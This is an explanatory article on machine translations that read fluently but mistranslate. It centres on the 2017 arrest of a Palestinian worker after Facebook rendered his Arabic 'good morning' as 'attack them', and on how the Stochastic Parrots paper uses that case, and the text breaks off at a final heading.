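# Fluent but wrong machine translations, and why people trust them

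## What machine translation does, and what makes a translation fluent or accurate

Machine translation uses software to turn text or speech from one language into another. People use it to read foreign news and menus, to write to relatives, and to communicate in hospitals and police stations when nobody in the room speaks both languages. In the major languages, the output now usually reads like ordinary prose, but it may not mean what the original meant.

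Suppose a Spanish pharmacist writes *No deje de tomar las pastillas aunque se sienta mejor*, which means "Don't stop taking the pills even if you feel better." Two programs put it into English:

- "Not to stop taking the pills although you feel yourself better."
- "Stop taking the pills when you feel better."

A patient would find the first version odd but keep taking the pills, whereas the second would seem normal and lead the patient to stop taking them.

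The Spanish sentence is the source text, and each English sentence is a target text. Fluency is how natural and grammatical a translation is in its own language, judged without the source. Adequacy is how fully and correctly a translation conveys the source's meaning. The clumsy version has low fluency and high adequacy. The smooth one is a fluent mistranslation, which reads well but conveys the wrong meaning.

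### Two qualities that need different evidence

Researchers have discussed fluency and adequacy since the 1960s, though some call adequacy "accuracy" or "faithfulness". In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) distinguish the two by the evidence needed to judge them. Anyone who knows the target language can judge fluency from the output alone, but judging adequacy also requires the source text, because adequacy is a relation between the two texts.

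An adequate translation also preserves ambiguity in the source when the target language allows it. Gain and colleagues give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected," in which the proposal could be Ravi's or Mohan's. A translation that makes it Mohan's is clearer than the original, but it adds a fact. Sometimes the translator has to be more specific than the source, because many languages require a grammatical gender where English needs none.

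Better systems tend to be both more fluent and more accurate, but not always. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) used translations from an annual competition in which experts mark each error. They ranked the competing systems once by fluency errors and once by adequacy (accuracy) errors. In 26% to 33% of the pairs of systems, depending on the language pair and year, the more fluent system was the less accurate one.

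*Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (Griebel and Underwood, 2026) found a similar tension in novels. Across 130,486 translated paragraphs from 106 novels, those that more closely resembled untranslated prose tended to score lower for faithfulness. This held for both human translators and Google Translate. The pattern was weaker, and often not statistically significant, for TranslateGemma, a translation system built on a large language model. Software measured both the resemblance and the faithfulness, so the result is suggestive at best.

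The faithfulness score in that study is an example of quality estimation, which automatically predicts how good a translation is without comparing it to a human translation. The more common kind of automatic score does use a human translation, called a reference. Some of these scores also use the source, but it may have little effect. Gain and colleagues tested COMET, a widely used score of this type, by keeping a good translation fixed and replacing the other inputs. For German to English, an unrelated source sentence lowered the average score from 0.89 to 0.85, while an unrelated reference lowered it to 0.43. A good reference carries most of the source's meaning, so such scores still catch many errors. But a patient or a police officer has no reference, so of the two kinds of score, only quality estimation could help them.

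### Three generations of systems

Google Translate has used all three main kinds of system. It started in 2006 with statistical methods, moved to neural networks in 2016, and now uses Gemini, Google's family of large language models.

Phrase-based statistical systems used a huge stock of short word sequences and their likely counterparts, which the software extracted from existing translations. To translate a sentence, the system looked up the pieces and joined them, using a separate model of the target language to favour the combinations that read best. The results were visibly pieced together, with word endings that did not agree and unfamiliar words that were often left untranslated.

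Neural machine translation replaced the stock of phrases with a single network trained on sentences paired with their translations. The network processes the whole source sentence, then produces the translation one word, or part of a word, at a time. Each choice depends on the entire source sentence and everything already written. The translation therefore has no joins between separately translated phrases.

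A large language model (LLM) is a general text model that learns to predict the next piece of text and translates when a user instructs it to. It trains mostly on ordinary writing, which is far more plentiful than translations, so it learns from much more natural prose than it would from translations alone. *How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?* (2023) compared an early LLM with Microsoft's neural translator. The GPT model wrote more fluent English from seven of the eight languages tested. It also tended to leave more source words without a counterpart in the translation, which can mean freer paraphrase or missing content, and it added closing punctuation where the source had none. The paper suggests that the model may have a built-in preference for well-formed sentences, even when that makes the translation somewhat less accurate.

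Fluency improved faster than accuracy in the move to neural systems. Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2018) measured the difference in *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*. Two annotators marked the errors in 100 news sentences that different systems had translated from English into Croatian. Between the phrase-based system and the neural one, the number of words with fluency errors fell from 641 to 188. Words with accuracy errors fell only from 369 to 266, and omissions rose from 35 to 49. In this small test of one language pair, most of the phrase-based system's errors were in fluency, while most of the neural system's were errors of meaning, which someone who reads only Croatian may have no way to see.

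*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compares phrase-based and neural translations of a German clause meaning that the police closed in on a man. The verb, *einkesselte*, was not in either system's training data. The phrase-based system produced "police einkesselte him", which is obviously useless, while the neural system produced "police stabbed him", which is fluent but wrong.

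Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, found the same difference on whole texts unlike the training material. The statistical systems' output was mostly adequate but not fluent, while the neural systems' output was mostly fluent but not adequate.

Those are old systems, and current ones are much better. On *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for LLMs, most models preserved meaning competently in well-resourced languages. Models do worse in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on. *ELR-1000* (Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues, 2025) asked six LLMs to translate recipes into English from ten languages of eastern India, most of them with very little text online. Translations scored higher on fluency than on adequacy across nearly all models and languages. Models translated star fruit as bamboo shoot, and for the hardest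 languages they wrote different recipes, with mushrooms or chicken curry where the cook had described silkworms. Giving the models background on the language and some sample translations helped a great deal. The test was small (three recipes per language, scored mostly by other LLMs), but a recipe for the wrong dish is clearly an error.

### The kinds of fluent mistranslation

All the outputs in the right-hand column below are good English.

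| Kind of error | What the source means | Fluent mistranslation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word sense | The claimant (in a lawsuit) | The requester |
| Dropped negation | Do not push the button. | Push the button. |
| Changed number or unit | Take 50 micrograms. | Take 50 milligrams. |
| Changed person or speaker | He hit her. | She hit him. |
| Omission | Take with food, never with alcohol. | Take with food. |
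| Invented content | Look around you. | Take heed of your own souls. |

Some of these errors are real. The last comes from Koehn and Knowles, who fed a line of film subtitles to a neural system trained only on translations of the Koran. Output like this, with content that the source does not support at all, is called a hallucinated translation. The first and third come from professional translators who spoke to the BBC, according to Colliander's Swedish news report *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (2026). One had found *le demandeur*, a French legal term for the claimant, translated as "the requester". The other had seen an AI system turn the Greek letter μ, for micro, into milli, which makes a dose a thousand times too large (the 50 is only an illustration). The button is a stock example that Klubička and colleagues use to explain accuracy errors, and the other two rows are invented.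 The Spanish phrase *le pegó* can mean either "he hit her" or "she hit him", so a system without context has to pick one.

A real error can fit more than one row of the table. The pill example at the start drops a negation and turns "even if" into "when". In the same French document, the phrase *Madame X, épouse Y*, which identifies a woman as the wife of Y, became a sentence about X getting married to Y.

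Some kinds of error are also easier for a reader to catch than others. A warning about souls looks odd in the middle of a film, but a wrong dose in milligrams looks like any other dose, and a missing clause leaves nothing for the reader to notice. The medical translator told the BBC that errors are now much harder to spot because the text flows and sounds natural.

### Who can check what

What a person can check depends on which of the two texts that person can read.

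A doctor who writes instructions in English for a patient who reads only Chinese is a source-only reader. The doctor knows what the message means but cannot tell whether the Chinese is accurate or even fluent. The usual check is backtranslation, which means translating the output back into the source language and comparing it with the original. It would have worked for the pharmacist, since "Stop taking the pills when you feel better" comes back into Spanish as an instruction to stop. But the backtranslation is also a machine translation, so it can introduce a new error or turn a bad translation back into something that looks fine.

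People who read only the source language can also look to the other person for clues. Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation*, interviewed 20 clinicians in the United States, who described using simpler words, watching the patient's face, and asking the patient to repeat the plan (teach-back). They had developed most of these habits with human interpreters. When a machine translates, the patient's answer must also pass through that machine.

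In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man over a post that Facebook's software had mistranslated. An officer who reads a suspect's post only in translation is a target-only reader, who can judge whether the text is fluent and seems plausible, but neither is a test of adequacy. Backtranslation doesn't help, because it produces text in the language the officer can't read. The officer can run the original through a second system and look for disagreements, as Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues report that users do in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*. But two systems that learned from similar text can make the same mistake, so agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. The officer could otherwise ask the writer or find someone who knows the language, but may not see the need when the translation reads as a clear, grammatical threat.

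A bilingual reader can check adequacy by comparing the two texts, while anyone else has to rely on more software or on the other party. One surgeon interviewed by Deng and colleagues used Google Translate only for Spanish, because that was the only language in which the surgeon could tell whether the result was correct. Comparing the texts still takes care. The two annotators in the Croatian study had the English in front of them, but their agreement on whether a sentence contained any error was 0.51 for the neural system's output and 0.80 for the phrase-based output, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Klubička and colleagues suspect that errors are less clear-cut in fluent text, though they caution against reading much into the comparison of these scores.

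When a doctor and patient who share no language talk through a translation system, the doctor understands only the source when speaking and only the translation when the patient answers. The same is true for the patient, so neither understands both a message and its translation.

Quality estimation is the only check that works the same way in every position, because the software compares the two texts itself. Its result is still a prediction and can be wrong.

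### How many people use it

According to Google's own figures in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026), people translate around a trillion words a month through its products, and more than a billion people a month ask Google for help with a translation. Google Translate covers almost 250 languages, or more than 60,000 possible language pairs. These figures don't include Microsoft, DeepL or other companies' chatbots.

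Most of this is harmless. The most commonly translated phrase is "thank you". But at this volume, even rare critical errors, meaning mistranslations that could cause serious harm if someone acted on them, add up. If one word in a million belonged to a critical error, critical errors would account for a million words a month. Errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly over the 60,000 language pairs, and Deng and colleagues worry that people who have learned to trust a tool in a well-resourced language will trust it just as much in another.

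Very few of these users can check a translation as a professional would. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025) describes a vast base of lay users, many with little or no expertise in the languages or the technology. Carpuat and colleagues cite an estimate that 99.97% of users are not professional translators. They also cite a survey of 2,520 public service professionals in the United Kingdom. A third had used machine translation at work, mostly in health and social care but also in legal, emergency and police services. Few had formal training in it, and many relied on their own devices and on public tools such as Google Translate and ChatGPT.

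## The 2017 arrest over a mistranslated Facebook post

On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a Facebook photo of himself beside a bulldozer on a building site in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the occupied West Bank. Facebook's software mistranslated his Arabic caption, a morning greeting, as a threat, and Israeli police arrested him within days. A 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, later used the case to argue that fluent text can mislead its readers.

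### The arrest and the official statements

The main account is *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017), which the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published a week after the post. Facebook translated the post as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and someone notified the district police. The bulldozer in the photo also worried the officers, who suspected the man of threatening to use one in an attack, as others had before. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. Officers questioned him, realised their mistake and released him after a few hours. He deleted the post and declined to speak to the paper.

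Civilians notified the police, a police spokesperson told the Jerusalem Post, according to Morgan's *Palestinian man arrested after Facebook wrongly translates post*, a report for the Australian broadcaster SBS. Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated “Good morning” as “Attack them”* cites the same newspaper for several complaints. Israel National News reported that locals had complained and that police then found the man at a building site. Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’* notes that the Israeli army monitors Palestinians' social media, but on the police's account the alarm came from people browsing Facebook, not from a monitoring program. Those people were presumably reading the translation, since the threat existed only there.

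It is less clear how the police discovered the mistranslation. The Jewish Press (2017) reported that the man kept insisting he had written "good morning", and that officers then brought in someone who could read Arabic.

The police confirmed more of the story to some reporters than to others. Their spokeswoman Luba Samri told AFP that officers had detained a Palestinian on suspicion of incitement and "immediately released" him once the suspicion proved false. Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), which carries the AFP report, adds that police would neither confirm nor deny the rest of Haaretz's story. A spokeswoman for the West Bank district gave the Times of Israel much the same short account, according to *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (Magid, 2017). Haaretz, however, reported that the district police "confirmed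 the details" and blamed a mistake in translation.

| Detail | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| Police wrongly arrested a man for incitement, then released him | Police, to AFP and the Times of Israel |
| Civilians reported the post | Police, to the Jerusalem Post |
| A translation mistake led to the arrest | Police, to Haaretz |
| Facebook's software made an error | Facebook, to Gizmodo |
| No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest | Haaretz, which other outlets repeat |
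| Officers called in an Arabic reader during questioning | The Jewish Press |

Only one newspaper reported that no officer who could read Arabic saw the post before the arrest, which is the most important detail for anyone drawing lessons from the case. The district police may have meant to include it when they confirmed "the details". It also fits the other facts, since an officer who read Arabic would have been unlikely to let the arrest go ahead.

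Necip Fazil Ayan, an engineering manager in Facebook's language technologies group, told Gizmodo that the company's systems had misinterpreted the post. Ayan said such mistakes "might happen from time to time" and that Facebook had taken steps to address this one. Ayan apologised to the man and his family.

Israel National News accepted the translation and reported that the man had uploaded a picture of himself next to a tractor with the words "Hurt them", quoted as though he had written them in English. The outlet also listed other things from his Facebook page, including Fatah emblems and a post in memory of Yasser Arafat, and reported that police were investigating whether he had a plot in mind or only wanted to encourage others. Its article doesn't include any mention of a translation or a correction.

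### How a greeting could become a threat

The man's caption was a single word, يصبحهم, rather than *sabah al-khayr*, the usual Arabic for "good morning". A commenter on the linguistics blog Language Log glossed it as "may He make them spend the morning", and it appears to be short for a colloquial wish that God may make their morning a good one. Several commenters thought that the word belonged to spoken Arabic and might be rare in the formal text from which translation systems learned, which is a common source of error with dialects.

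Press reports attributed the mistake to one letter, but disagreed on which letter and even on which language. Magid wrote that a single letter separates the colloquial greeting from "hurt them". The Jewish Press reported that the software read the word as *yidbach-hum*, "murder them". Alphr's *Man arrested because of a Facebook mistranslation* (2017) misstated the claim as a one-letter difference between the Arabic greeting and the Hebrew for "attack them", which is impossible because the two languages use different alphabets.

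The commenters under Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) did better. Arabic normally leaves out short vowels, so the caption consists of six consonants, and a small slip or a different choice of vowels gives a different word:

| Consonants | What would have happened | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| y-ṣ-b-ḥ-h-m | Correct reading | May He give them a (good) morning |
| y-dh-b-ḥ-h-m | One letter replaced | He slaughters them |
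| y-ṣ-b-h-m | One letter dropped | It hurts them |
| y-ṣ-b-ḥ-h-m | Rare dictionary sense | He attacks them in the morning |
| y-ṣ-b-ḥ-h-m | Read as the verb "to become" | Become them |

One commenter objected to the "slaughter" theory because software that took the word to mean "slaughter" should have written "slaughter", not the milder "hurt". The theory that a letter was dropped fits the English output better. The rare "slaughter" sense appears in at least one Arabic dictionary, but the commenter who found it had never seen it before, and compared choosing it to reading "Can you draw them?" as a question about disembowelling people. The last row shows Google Translate's version of the same caption, according to Quartz.

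Facebook may have produced the Hebrew by translating the Arabic into English first, as one commenter suggested. Translation services often do this when they have too little text in a language pair. The Hebrew verb in the translation can mean to strike, to harm or to hurt someone's feelings, and it shares a root with the noun for a terrorist attack. A single error, translating the Arabic as "hurt them", could therefore explain both the English and the Hebrew, with the Hebrew sounding more violent. Nobody outside Facebook could check this.

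Haaretz added to the confusion by reporting that, according to Arabic speakers, the "English transliteration used by Facebook" was not a real Arabic word but could look like the verb "to hurt". A transliteration spells a word in another alphabet, as *sabah al-khayr* does above. The Language Log post questioned why a transliteration would be involved, and suggested that the cause might be "a human misunderstanding of the computer misunderstanding". A day after Haaretz's story, The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestinian arrested after posting 'Good morning' on Facebook* (2017) turned Haaretz's claim into a technical explanation, in which Facebook used a service that translates letter by letter. Facebook's description of its system includes no such step.

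In August 2017, two months before the arrest, Facebook announced in *Transitioning entirely to neural machine translation* that it had replaced phrase-based systems with neural ones for all of its more than 2,000 translation directions. A neural system therefore probably made this error, and Alphr juxtaposed the two events, but no source confirms the link. Facebook's apology does not identify the system, and its description of the neural system suggests more than one possible cause. When a word had no direct counterpart in the network's vocabulary, the software looked it up in a bilingual list built automatically from the training data. If the software handled the greeting this way, a bad entry in the list could have caused the mistranslation.

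The output was also two words long, and a phrase-based system could have written "hurt them" just as easily, so the arrest is weak evidence that neural systems in particular are dangerous. It is better evidence that readers trust a wrong translation when it makes sense. Google's "become them" was just as wrong, but anyone who saw it under a photo of a man with a bulldozer would have guessed that the translation had failed.

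### Why the police acted on it

At least four things had to come together, and only one of them was Facebook's doing.

The mistranslation made the post sound hostile. It was not the only such error at the time. Quartz mentions a mother in El Paso who had called her children "Mexicanitos" in a post, a word Facebook translated as an ethnic slur.

Nobody checked the original post. That mistake was the easiest to fix, because the police evidently had access to someone who could read Arabic, or could have found one within hours. The greeting was colloquial, but Haaretz's Arabic speakers thought any of them would have seen that the translation did not match it.

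The photo fitted both "hurt them" and "good morning", but the officers had only been given the first reading. The bulldozer in it made "hurt them" look like a plan, although the man worked on a building site, where people pose with the machinery. The picture also included a cup of coffee, which fits "good morning". Facebook's August announcement named the photo accompanying a post as context that future systems might use, though it isn't obvious that this would have helped here.

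Finally, the police expected attacks of this kind, and had reason to. In 2014, Morgan recalls, a Palestinian man hijacked an excavator, killed a pedestrian and overturned a bus. An officer who ignored a real threat would bear serious blame, so holding an innocent man for a few hours may have looked like the smaller risk.

If everyone who complained had read the same translation, their complaints together were no better evidence of what the Arabic caption meant than a single complaint, though several can feel more convincing. The officers who then looked at the post read the same two words.

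Facebook and the police both blamed the translation. Facebook promised to address the specific error, and the police agreed that the right translation was "good morning". In their reported statements, neither mentioned any change to how officers handle posts in languages they cannot read.

### How many translated threats are real

When an officer knows only that a post's machine translation reads as a threat, the chance that the threat is real depends less on the software's general quality than most people expect, because real threats are rare.

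Suppose that one post in a million is a real threat, and that the software always translates real threats correctly but turns one innocent post in 100,000 into a threat. These figures are made up to keep the arithmetic easy. Ten million posts would then include 10 real threats and about 100 innocent posts mistranslated as threats, so only about 1 in 11 threatening translations would be real.

In this example, the software translates 99.999% of innocent posts without introducing a threat, yet ten out of every eleven threatening translations are wrong. In the next table, only the error rate changes.

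| Innocent posts that become threats (assumed) | False threats in ten million posts | Real threats in ten million posts | Share of threatening translations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 10 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 10 | 10 in 11 |

The answer depends on the ratio between the two rates. Threats may well be more common in some places than on Facebook as a whole, and if one post in 100,000 were a real threat, even the worst software in the table would be right half the time. An officer in the West Bank could reasonably argue for a rate that high, but would still arrest as many innocent people as guilty ones.

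Other evidence helps only as far as it separates real threats from mistranslated ones. Suppose bulldozers appeared ten times as often in the photos of people making real threats as in the photos of people whose innocent posts were mistranslated as threats (another invented figure). The odds of a real threat in the first example would then rise from 10 against 100 to 100 against 100, which is even. The factor is surely smaller than ten for a man who works with bulldozers.

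Reading the original separates real threats from mistranslations much better. If a person who knows Arabic reads all 110 posts, keeps every real threat and catches 99 of the 100 mistranslations, 11 posts remain and 10 of them are real threats. That takes reading 110 posts out of ten million. But the person only sees posts whose translations look threatening, so they would miss a real threat that the software translated as something harmless. The example assumes this doesn't happen.

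Facebook announced in August 2017 that it was producing 4.5 billion translations a day. If each were a different post, the first set of assumed rates would yield 4,500 real threats and 45,000 false ones every day. The number of posts was lower, because one post can be translated into many languages (Quartz wrote "posts" where Facebook had written "translations"). The share of false alarms would be the same at any volume, but a higher volume puts more innocent people under suspicion and requires more staff to clear them. Most false threats would pass without anyone complaining, but an organisation that scans translated posts automatically would see all of them. A threatening translation is therefore a decent reason to look at the original, but a poor reason to arrest anyone.

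It is unclear whether the staff will be there. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that employees of Meta, Facebook's parent company, complain that it has cut human moderators in favour of AI systems. They told the Guardian that these systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, since Meta's numbers are averages and could hide much worse results in particular languages. Moderation is a different task from translation, but the same arithmetic of rare events applies to it.

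### Automatic translation on Meta's platforms since then

Meta still translates posts automatically and is extending the feature. In December 2026, its text-based network Threads was testing automatic English translations of Chinese, Japanese and Korean posts for users in the United States, according to *Threads tests automatic post translations* (Hutchinson, 2026).

Meta's best-known translation error since the arrest came in July 2025, when Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted in Kannada that he had paid his respects to the actress B. Saroja Devi, who had just died. Meta's English version began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday multilingual star, senior actress B." followed by a new sentence about viewing "Sarojadevi's earthly body". The software seems to have treated the full stop after her initial as the end of a sentence, and it reported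 her death as his. Orie's CNN report, *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister’s death*, places the error on Instagram, but a screenshot that circulated online shows the chief minister's official Facebook page.

This mistranslation was not very fluent. The sentence breaks down halfway through, but at least one reader still didn't blame the software. DigitEYE India's fact check *Siddaramaiah’s tweet on Saroja Devi’s demise translated as he passed away* (2025) describes a Facebook user who took the machine's English for the chief minister's office's own and shared the screenshot, joking that the office needed English teachers. The only sign that the text was a machine translation was a small link below it, "Rate this translation". The same invitation had appeared under the mistranslated greeting in 2017.

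Chief Minister Siddaramaiah's office made the same point to Meta. His media adviser, K. V. Prabhakar, wrote in an email that many users "may not realise" they are reading an automatic translation rather than the original message (The South First, *Siddaramaiah raises concern regarding faulty auto translation of Kannada content*, 2025). He called the Kannada translations "frequently inaccurate and, in some cases, grossly misleading", and asked Meta to suspend them until they improved and to work with Kannada experts. Siddaramaiah also warned citizens on X that the translations they see are often wrong.

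Prabhakar sent the email on 16 July, and Meta apologised the next day, saying it had "fixed an issue that briefly caused this inaccurate Kannada translation". The South First's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation, claims to have fixed issue* (2025) attributes the error to Meta's AI translation model. The fix was only partial. On the Friday, Orie found that the English version now had the actress "who passed away yesterday" paying "his last respects". This version reads better than the first and no longer reports a living person as dead, but it makes the dead actress the mourner. Kannada is a widely spoken language, with about 45 million first-language speakers in the early 2010s.

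In September 2026, *Trust tech translation?* (Holderness, 2026) described another case, found by a user of the social network Bluesky. The BBC's Welsh-language news service had posted a story on Facebook, and in the English version two farmers had "completed an ethnic harvesting challenge" and raised money to remember "two of the victims". The Bluesky user explained that the farmers had sheared sheep for 24 hours for charity. Holderness, who doesn't read Welsh, thought this more plausible and asked for a Welsh speaker to confirm it.

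The first words of the Welsh post survive in its web address and support the user's account. They describe two farmers from north Powys completing *her gneifio eithriadol*, an exceptional shearing challenge. *Gneifio*, shearing, became "harvesting", which is close in meaning. *Eithriadol*, exceptional, became "ethnic", perhaps because the two words begin similarly. North Powys, which is part of a county, became "the Powys village". The result, under the BBC's name, is a grammatical English sentence that strongly suggests an atrocity.

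## What the Stochastic Parrots paper argues about translation

More than three years after the arrest, the case appeared in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper that examined the risks of ever larger language models and asked whether they could be too big. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Angelina McMillan-Major worked at the University of Washington. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell (credited as "Shmargaret Shmitchell") had led an AI ethics team at Google. Both lost their jobs there in a dispute that began with a draft of the paper, which made it famous before it was published in March 2021 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

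The paper discusses translation in one paragraph, as part of a list of risks. Most of the paper covers other topics, such as the energy used in training, web data too vast for anyone to document, and the prejudices that models absorb from that data. The translation paragraph depends on a theory of reading set out just before it, in the passage that introduces the phrase "stochastic parrot".

### Why coherence depends on the reader

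Bender and colleagues start from how people talk to each other. A speaker chooses words by guessing what the listener already knows. The listener works out what the speaker probably meant, which is often more than the words literally mean. If someone says "It's cold in here", a listener may close the window.

When people read a stranger's writing, they form a rough picture of the writer and use it to interpret the text. They do this automatically, so they also do it with text that nobody wrote. For this reason, Bender and colleagues call machine text only "seemingly" coherent and say that coherence is in the eye of the beholder.

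Older language models rarely raised the issue, because they predicted each word from the previous five or fewer and soon drifted off topic. Newer ones stay on topic for paragraphs. The paper reproduces GPT-3's answer to a question about the leader of a Russian mercenary group, a full career history with dates, units and postings. It reads like an encyclopaedia entry, so a reader would naturally assume that someone had looked up the details.

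Bender and colleagues argue that text generated by a language model has no basis in an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. Their reasoning comes from Bender and Koller (2020), who argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn meaning. Form here means the words as marks or sounds, without what they stand for. Their best-known illustration is an intelligent octopus that eavesdrops on people's messages. However clever it is, it learns only patterns in the messages, because it has never seen the things they are about.

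The Stochastic Parrots paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they tend to combine, with no reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a parrot repeats words without meaning them.

The Stochastic Parrots paper claims that readers read meaning and intention into any text that looks like language, and that models have no meaning to convey. People often treat these as one claim. Most of the later dispute over the paper is about models, but its paragraph on translation is mostly about readers.

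### The translation paragraph, claim by claim

The paragraph is short but makes several claims, and the support for them varies a good deal.

| Claim | What supports it in the paper |
|---|---|
| Translation systems frequently produce output that is wrong but fluent | Observation, without a figure |
| More fluent output seems more accurate to readers | One user study |
| Some readers don't see the original or can't read it | Observation |
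| These readers take the translation for what the author meant | The theory of reading above, and the arrest |
| Real harm can follow | Observation: the arrest |
| Large models could remove the remaining clues to errors in longer passages | Forecast, with a second citation of the same study |

Bender and colleagues write that machine translations are "frequently" fluent but wrong. In *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), which they cite, Martindale and Carpuat call such translations "misleading" but rare, having counted 434 among 43,911 segments (usually sentences), or 0.99%, in the output of systems entered in a 2016 translation competition.

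If the errors fell at random, a text of 70 sentences would have an even chance of containing at least one. Someone reading single sentences would seldom meet a misleading translation, but someone reading long documents would meet them often. The count comes from news text in languages well enough supported to be included in a competition, so it probably understates the problem in other kinds of text and other languages.

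Martindale and Carpuat's study was a pilot survey with 89 usable responses, and it measured how far people trusted a translation rather than how accurate they thought it was. It is reasonable to infer one from the other, since few people would trust a translation they believed to be wrong. But the Stochastic Parrots paper makes a general claim that fluency changes how accurate a translation seems, and in 2021 it had only this small survey to support it. Martindale and Carpuat do give a good reason to expect the effect, which is that people who can't read the original can judge a translation's fluency for themselves but not its accuracy.

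The forecast about longer passages has the least support. Each example in the survey was only two or three segments long, so the study can't show what happens over several pages. The mechanism is still plausible. Suppose a witness statement in Spanish uses *le pegó* several times, meaning "she hit him" each time. A system that translates one sentence at a time may write "he hit her" in one place and "she hit him" in another, and the reader would notice the contradiction. A large model that translates the whole statement is more likely to use one reading throughout. If that reading is wrong, the translation swaps the attacker and the victim every time, and nothing in the English looks odd.

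The longer text also gives the model more evidence about who hit whom, so it should make this mistake less often, but readers may notice fewer of the mistakes that remain. Suppose an old system makes 100 serious errors in a large batch of documents and readers notice 60 of them because the English is strange. A newer system makes only 50, but readers notice 5, so it misleads them 45 times instead of 40. These numbers are invented, and slightly different ones would favor the newer system. Bender and colleagues offer no evidence on which effect is larger, and they present the point as something "easy to imagine".

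### A real author, misrepresented

Bender and colleagues note that translation "differs somewhat" from the other risks on their list, because the author of the original did mean something.

Another risk is that extremists could fill a message board with machine-written posts in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, so that a recruit feels surrounded by like-minded people. The recruit wrongly believes that those people exist, whereas the reader of a mistranslation attributes the wrong meaning to a real author.

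The difference also affects accountability, which Bender and colleagues relate to the whole list. They worry that synthetic text can enter a conversation without any person or organisation being answerable for it. This matters to them partly because someone should be responsible for whether a text is true, and partly because who says something affects what it means.

A mistranslated post seems to have someone answerable for it, because it carries its author's name. When Facebook's software mistranslated a man's post as "attack them", the police questioned him. A reader blamed the Karnataka chief minister's office for Meta's bad English, and the "ethnic harvesting challenge" appeared under the BBC's name. Nobody is answerable for purely synthetic text, but the wrong person is held answerable for a mistranslation. "Stochastic Parrots" doesn't make this point explicitly, but it follows from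 the paper's remarks on translation and accountability taken together, and it is probably the paper's most useful point for anyone who handles translated evidence.

The author also can't easily object, because authors rarely see their own posts in translation. In a face-to-face conversation, a puzzled listener can ask "Did you mean that?" In the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) pointed out that readers at a distance can't confirm or correct their understanding, yet still imagine a mind behind the text.

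The same lecture has an example of how far a listener's conclusions can go beyond what a speaker said. One person wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. The other says yes. The first person concludes that the other thinks they should take the umbrella, and the other objects, "I didn't say that." Even when both people speak the same language, the listener infers a claim from the words, then guesses from the claim what the speaker wants. Someone reading a mistranslation does the same, but starts from the wrong words. The officers saw "attack them" and a photo of a bulldozer, and inferred a plan to use one as a weapon. The builder had no chance to object that he hadn't said that until he was in custody.

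Bender and colleagues suggest testing systems whose owners steer the output by asking whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of that output. Translation services mostly fail this test. Facebook apologised for the error, but it had never vouched for the sentence the way a sworn interpreter vouches for testimony.

### What the arrest can support

The arrest is an awkward example for a paper about large language models, because the software that mistranslated the caption was almost certainly not one. The caption was also a single word, and Bender and colleagues acknowledge that it was short. The case therefore has no bearing on whether large models hide errors over longer passages.

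The builder's arrest supports a criticism that the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg made before the conference. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, Goldberg (2021) endorsed most of the paper's content but thought that it attacked the wrong target, because every danger it describes also applies to small models. He warned that people who accept the paper's framing may conclude that small models are safe. Goldberg overstates his case a little when he writes that none of the paper's concerns depend on size, because one claim in the translation paragraph does, the forecast about longer passages.

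Gebru replied on social media that "model size" was meant to include the size of the training data. Goldberg answered that the paper shows only that a lot of data isn't enough to guarantee quality, not that there can be too much. His answer looks right for translation, though limited, because the languages with the worst translations are the ones with the least text.

Bender and colleagues recognize this, and their preferred remedy is better data for more languages. They praise Masakhane, a project in which African researchers and speakers build translation systems for their own languages, and note that it doesn't involve amassing terabytes of text.

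Goldberg's other complaint was political. He read the paper's list of risks as a prescription for how models should behave, including that they should not produce slurs or abuse, and objected that a model of language ought to know the language as people use it. Several readers replied under his post that the paper only describes risks. Whoever is right about the paper, Goldberg's point is a strong one for translation, because an accurate translation of an insult or a threat must keep the hostility. A system that had learned to avoid hostile language might produce a fluent mistranslation that makes a real threat sound mild.

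### Whether the argument needs models to lack meaning

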